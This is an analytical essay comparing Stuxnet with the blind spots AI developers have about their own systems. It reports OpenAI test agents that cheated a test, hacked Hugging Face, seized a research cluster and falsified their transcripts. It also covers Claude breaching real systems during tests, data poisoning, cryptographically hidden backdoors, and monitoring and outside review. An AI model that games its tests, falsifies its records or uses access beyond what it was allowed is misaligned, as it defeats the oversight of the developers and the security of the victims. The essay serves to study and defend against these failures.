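| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems |
| 16 July | Were by now attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19–21 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents; it stopped the tests, contacted Hugging Face and went public |

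The alert that ended the tests came 68 days after the first note. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, an article based on a talk by two OpenAI researchers in early August, described the company as "completely oblivious" for most of the two months before the attack. OpenAI's technical report partly corrects this, acknowledging that some staff saw the messages in late May and that responders knew about the message board on 27 June. But the leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not realise what the agents had been using the server for, and rebuilding it erased the messages only as a side effect.

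The agents had hidden very little of this. Their early notes were ordinary files on a company server, which anyone with access could have opened. OpenAI also had programs that flag signs of misconduct in a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the system in use by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because by then investigators knew what to look for. Still, OpenAI had a working check that it did not use, much as Natanz could have used an uninfected workstation.

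Joshua Saxe, a former technical lead for AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that basic, well-known precautions would have prevented this incident and similar ones at other companies. He blamed the pressure to release models quickly and compared training teams' security habits to those of a university computer lab. He was drawing on his experience at Meta and said he could not describe exactly what had happened inside the other companies.

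Developers can also be wrong about a system that nobody has tampered with. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its model Claude broke into real organisations' systems during tests of its hacking skills. Claude's instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

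The first premise is therefore largely true. For months, staff at both companies acted on a wrong picture of their systems. The cause was different at Natanz, where operators' screens showed false pressure readings. The developers had mostly accurate records, but either nobody had read them or the wrong people had.

### False entries in the transcripts

Some of the agents went further and falsified records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside investigators, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to pass a test they could not pass honestly. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated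 scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to change what the transcripts showed.

Eventually they could run one command while the transcript showed a different one. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or

96 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 7.4 per cent.

These entries were false readings, like the looped pressures at Natanz, but far cruder. Every one the investigators noticed was a small trial that a careful reader could spot, and the preparations for it were visible earlier in the same transcript. The agents often stated outright what they were doing in their reasoning, which they made no effort to disguise. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A typical example of the worst cases was a malicious software change submitted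 with a misleading description.

OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scoring and monitoring programs read. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied, but both could be true. A log can accurately record an answer that was falsified before it reached the log. Similarly, the display software at Natanz correctly showed the false values it received.

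The investigators could not rule out more skilful falsification. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for false entries, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Wijk and colleagues found several instances of tampering that its search had missed.

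Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, concludes from this and other incidents that current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers. But these are all incidents that people discovered, so they would leave out any AI that had concealed its actions well. Rein also recommends protecting the systems that record and display what an AI does as carefully as any other critical security equipment, which is sound advice even if his conclusion is wrong.

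### Code that people can read but mostly don't

The second premise, that developers cannot inspect everything, applies differently to ordinary software and to model weights. Ordinary software is readable, but there is now a great deal of it. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer's daily output was more than 45 times what it had been in 2024. If reading a colleague's new code took an engineer one hour a day in 2024, it would now take more than 45 hours a day at the same pace.

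Such code goes unread, but it isn't hidden as Stuxnet's blocks were. Programmers' standard tools keep a history of every change, which anyone who becomes suspicious can check.

People sometimes catch an attack by reading the code. Understanding AI describes a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5, without being asked, submitted a malicious update to a real open-source project. The project's owner spotted the malicious code and rejected the update. The owner was checking a single change, which is much easier than checking thousands of AI-written changes a week.

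Companies can use AI to help check code, but if the model that reviews the code is a copy of the one that wrote it, both may have the same backdoor, and the reviewing model could approve what the other planted. A model from another developer would be a better check, for the same reason that Wheeler tested a compiler with an unrelated one. It would still be a weak check if both developers had trained their models on the same poisoned text.

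### Weights that nobody can read in full

Poisoned text can compromise a model even when it makes up very little of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025), who planted a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 malicious documents were enough in every case, even though the larger models learned from far more text. For the largest model, those documents made up roughly 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

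Spot checks would probably miss so few documents. Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 250 of them malicious, and staff read 100,000 chosen at random. They can expect to come across

100,000 × 250 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.25

malicious documents. That gives them about a 22 per cent chance of seeing even one, which they would then have to recognise.

The result is less alarming than it first sounds, because the backdoor in the main experiment made a model produce gibberish when a particular phrase appeared, which is easy to measure but of little use to a saboteur. Even the largest model tested was small by commercial standards. The experiment also leaves open whether 250 documents could teach a model something subtle, such as writing insecure software for one customer, and whether that behaviour would survive the later stages of training. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models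 in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones.

A mathematical result suggests that examining the finished model might not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that nobody can feasibly find. One of its two main constructions works against testers who can only send the model inputs and look at its answers. The backdoor responds to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, so finding it by trial would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is impractical. Anyone who could examine how the model works might still notice the part that checks signatures.

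The other construction stays hidden even from someone who examines the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model in which some of the numbers are meant to be random. The trainer instead chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is intractable, though nobody has proved this.

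The theorem shows that no method can be guaranteed to find every backdoor, but it does not show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are undetectable. It also assumes that the attacker controls the training, and someone who only slips documents into the data has much less control over the result. Large language models are also much more complicated than the models in the second construction. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) later extended the idea to deliberately scrambled neural networks and, with further assumptions, to language models.

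Defenders may not need to find a backdoor to make it useless. Goldwasser and three other colleagues showed in 2024 that this is possible for some tasks. Suppose the correct answer f(x) depends on the input x in a purely linear way. Instead of giving the model x, which might contain the trigger, a user can pick a random r and calculate

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

The model receives two inputs, and neither is likely to contain the trigger. The methods cover somewhat more general cases, but all require the task to have a known mathematical structure, and nobody knows of such a structure for writing software or answering questions. The 2022 paper also mentions a simpler defence for its second construction, in which the customer supplies the random numbers and verifies that the trainer used them.

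Researchers can also study what happens inside a model while it runs. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, so his team is shifting towards safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on this technique. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

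The second premise is therefore stronger for model weights than it was for Natanz. An engineer there could have read the controller's whole program from an uninfected workstation, but AI developers can make an exact copy of a model's weights on a trustworthy computer and still not know everything the model will do.

### What could serve as a separate gauge

The third premise is that developers lack independent channels, or don't use the ones they have. In the OpenAI incident, the most useful channel was the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the intrusion in its own security records, using an AI system that separates warning signs from everyday noise. The company then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands, so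 it ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers. As a result, no OpenAI model helped reconstruct what turned out to be an attack by OpenAI's agents.

The two companies could then compare evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Neither company had to rely on the agents' account of their actions. But outsiders notice only what affects them, so Hugging Face would not have noticed if the agents had tampered with OpenAI's training data instead.

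Customers are another outside source of evidence, since they use a model in situations its developer never tested. They might notice that a model has become worse, but they usually cannot tell sabotage from an unpopular update. If a backdoor targeted only one organisation, other customers would have nothing to report.

Network monitoring at OpenAI worked better than the outcome suggests. The alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from tools that monitor computers and accounts, so none depended on the agents' own reports. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The responders correctly identified its source but did not think it was serious enough to stop the test. A separate gauge at Natanz would have had the same weakness, because a worried technician would still have needed someone willing to shut down a cascade.

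Electricity meters can reveal much less. Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips at one kilowatt each, or 50 megawatts. A secret job on another 500 chips would add 1 per cent, which ordinary variation could easily mask. A meter would not detect tampering like fast16's, which changed the numbers in a calculation but hardly changed the amount of work. Data centres also use industrial controllers to manage power and cooling, so their meters are independent only if the readings bypass any controllers an attacker could have reached.

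Repeating the work on other computers is more promising. Few companies could afford to repeat the whole training of a large model, but they could save its weights at regular intervals and repeat a few stretches chosen at random. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches and a separate team repeats 20 of them. An attacker who had tampered with 50 would face a detection chance of about

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent,

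while one who had tampered with a single stretch would face only a 2 per cent chance. The results rarely match exactly, because large groups of chips round and add numbers in slightly different orders. The team would have to accept small differences, and an attacker might hide a small change among them.

A repeat run also reproduces any problem in its inputs. Poisoned documents would give the second model the same backdoor as the first, and the two results would agree, just as results from two computers infected with fast16 would. To avoid this, the second team would need its own computers and its own copy of the data from before the tampering.

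### Outside reviewers

Outsiders can serve as an independent channel if they can see evidence the company hasn't filtered. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried this with several levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that conflicted with the company's.

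Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

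The review was also limited because the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. They could test Anthropic's reasoning but could not look for evidence it had left out. A second engineer at Natanz would have had the same problem if given only the control room's printouts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication too, though Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

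Better access led METR to a more critical conclusion on a related question. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic supplied extensive unpublished data and a private version of the Risk Report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In an assessment published alongside the review, METR said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't use that evidence to check METR's conclusion.

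An outside request can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, it came across another set of transcripts and found the January break-in among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. The breadth of the search is reassuring, but Claude was judging transcripts of its own behaviour.

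The outside investigators at OpenAI had to return twice because the data they first received were incomplete, but they believe they eventually received the vast majority of the relevant activity. They and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI set the period, which excluded the agents' behaviour during training in May and the later attacks on OpenAI's own network. Wijk and colleagues still found the false transcript entries, so even a restricted review can reveal something. The third premise is therefore only partly right, because AI companies have more independent channels than the staff at Natanz are known to have had, but they control what most of those channels can show.

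### A target that keeps changing

The fourth premise is that the attacker knows enough to deceive the developers. At Natanz, the number of centrifuges in each stage of a cascade, the valves and the normal pressures stayed much the same for months, and Stuxnet's makers probably rehearsed on a full copy of the equipment. AI companies, by contrast, change their models and training software constantly. Code written to alter one version of a training program might stop working, or cause an obvious crash, when engineers replace that version the following week.

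Many people also work on these systems, and any of them may investigate a slow test or an unexplained error, as Freund did with XZ Utils. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike within days, whereas the owners of Natanz, a closed plant, could not easily ask foreign specialists for help.

But some of what an AI company relies on changes slowly. Its programs run on operating systems, standard libraries and chips that thousands of other organisations also use, and the attackers in the SolarWinds and XZ Utils cases targeted widely used software. Having many engineers can also leave some of them without knowledge they need. At OpenAI, the people who repaired the server in July were not the ones who had seen the message board in May.

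Constant change also hinders an attacker less if it works inside the system and can adapt. Stuxnet followed instructions written in advance, and changing them meant building a new version and getting it into the plant. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had a new message board one day after the tests resumed on the repaired server. An AI that writes most of a company's code would learn about changes as it made them.

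However, the agents' knowledge had large gaps. OpenAI found that most of them already had the answer they needed to pass the test. They had read a published description of the test and expected a second check on how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get around this nonexistent check. Stuxnet's makers had to get past real sensors and staff, and could not have succeeded with an error of that size.

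### Who would want to do it

The agents also had a much narrower motive than a saboteur. They were trying to get a good score, and misleading OpenAI's staff was not usually part of the plan. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. During earlier training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded some agents for cheating and for tampering with their surroundings, which OpenAI thinks made the later behaviour more likely.

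A wish to deceive a scoring program is somewhat less worrying than a wish to deceive people, but it can have much the same effect, because developers read the scores too. A model that had learned to falsify its results would mislead them about what it could do, even if its training had never involved a human judge.

Some of the agents refused to take part or left the message board, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. But none is reported to have told the staff, as the host of ChinaTalk pointed out. Human conspiracies often fail because someone talks, but a company cannot count on that when many of its workers are copies of one model. In the same interview, Saxe said that current models can carry out every stage of a cyberattack but not yet very stealthily, and that this might change within a year.

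Evidence about deliberate sabotage by people is thinner. In OpenAI's account, the code most like Stuxnet's came from the company's own agents, not from a spy or a disloyal employee. From 9 July, an agent placed altered software in the package server's store under a trusted program's name, so later requests for that program could have received the altered version. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no sign that anything had run the altered software. The aim was to make a test easier to pass. The SolarWinds attackers also delivered their code under a trusted name, but their altered version reached thousands of customers.

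At least one commercial model has also reportedly been poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code collections. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Pliny wanted people to know about the backdoor, and it did not falsify what DeepSeek's engineers saw of their own systems.

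Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings, one of which is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The section on that claim takes up less than a page in the public version.
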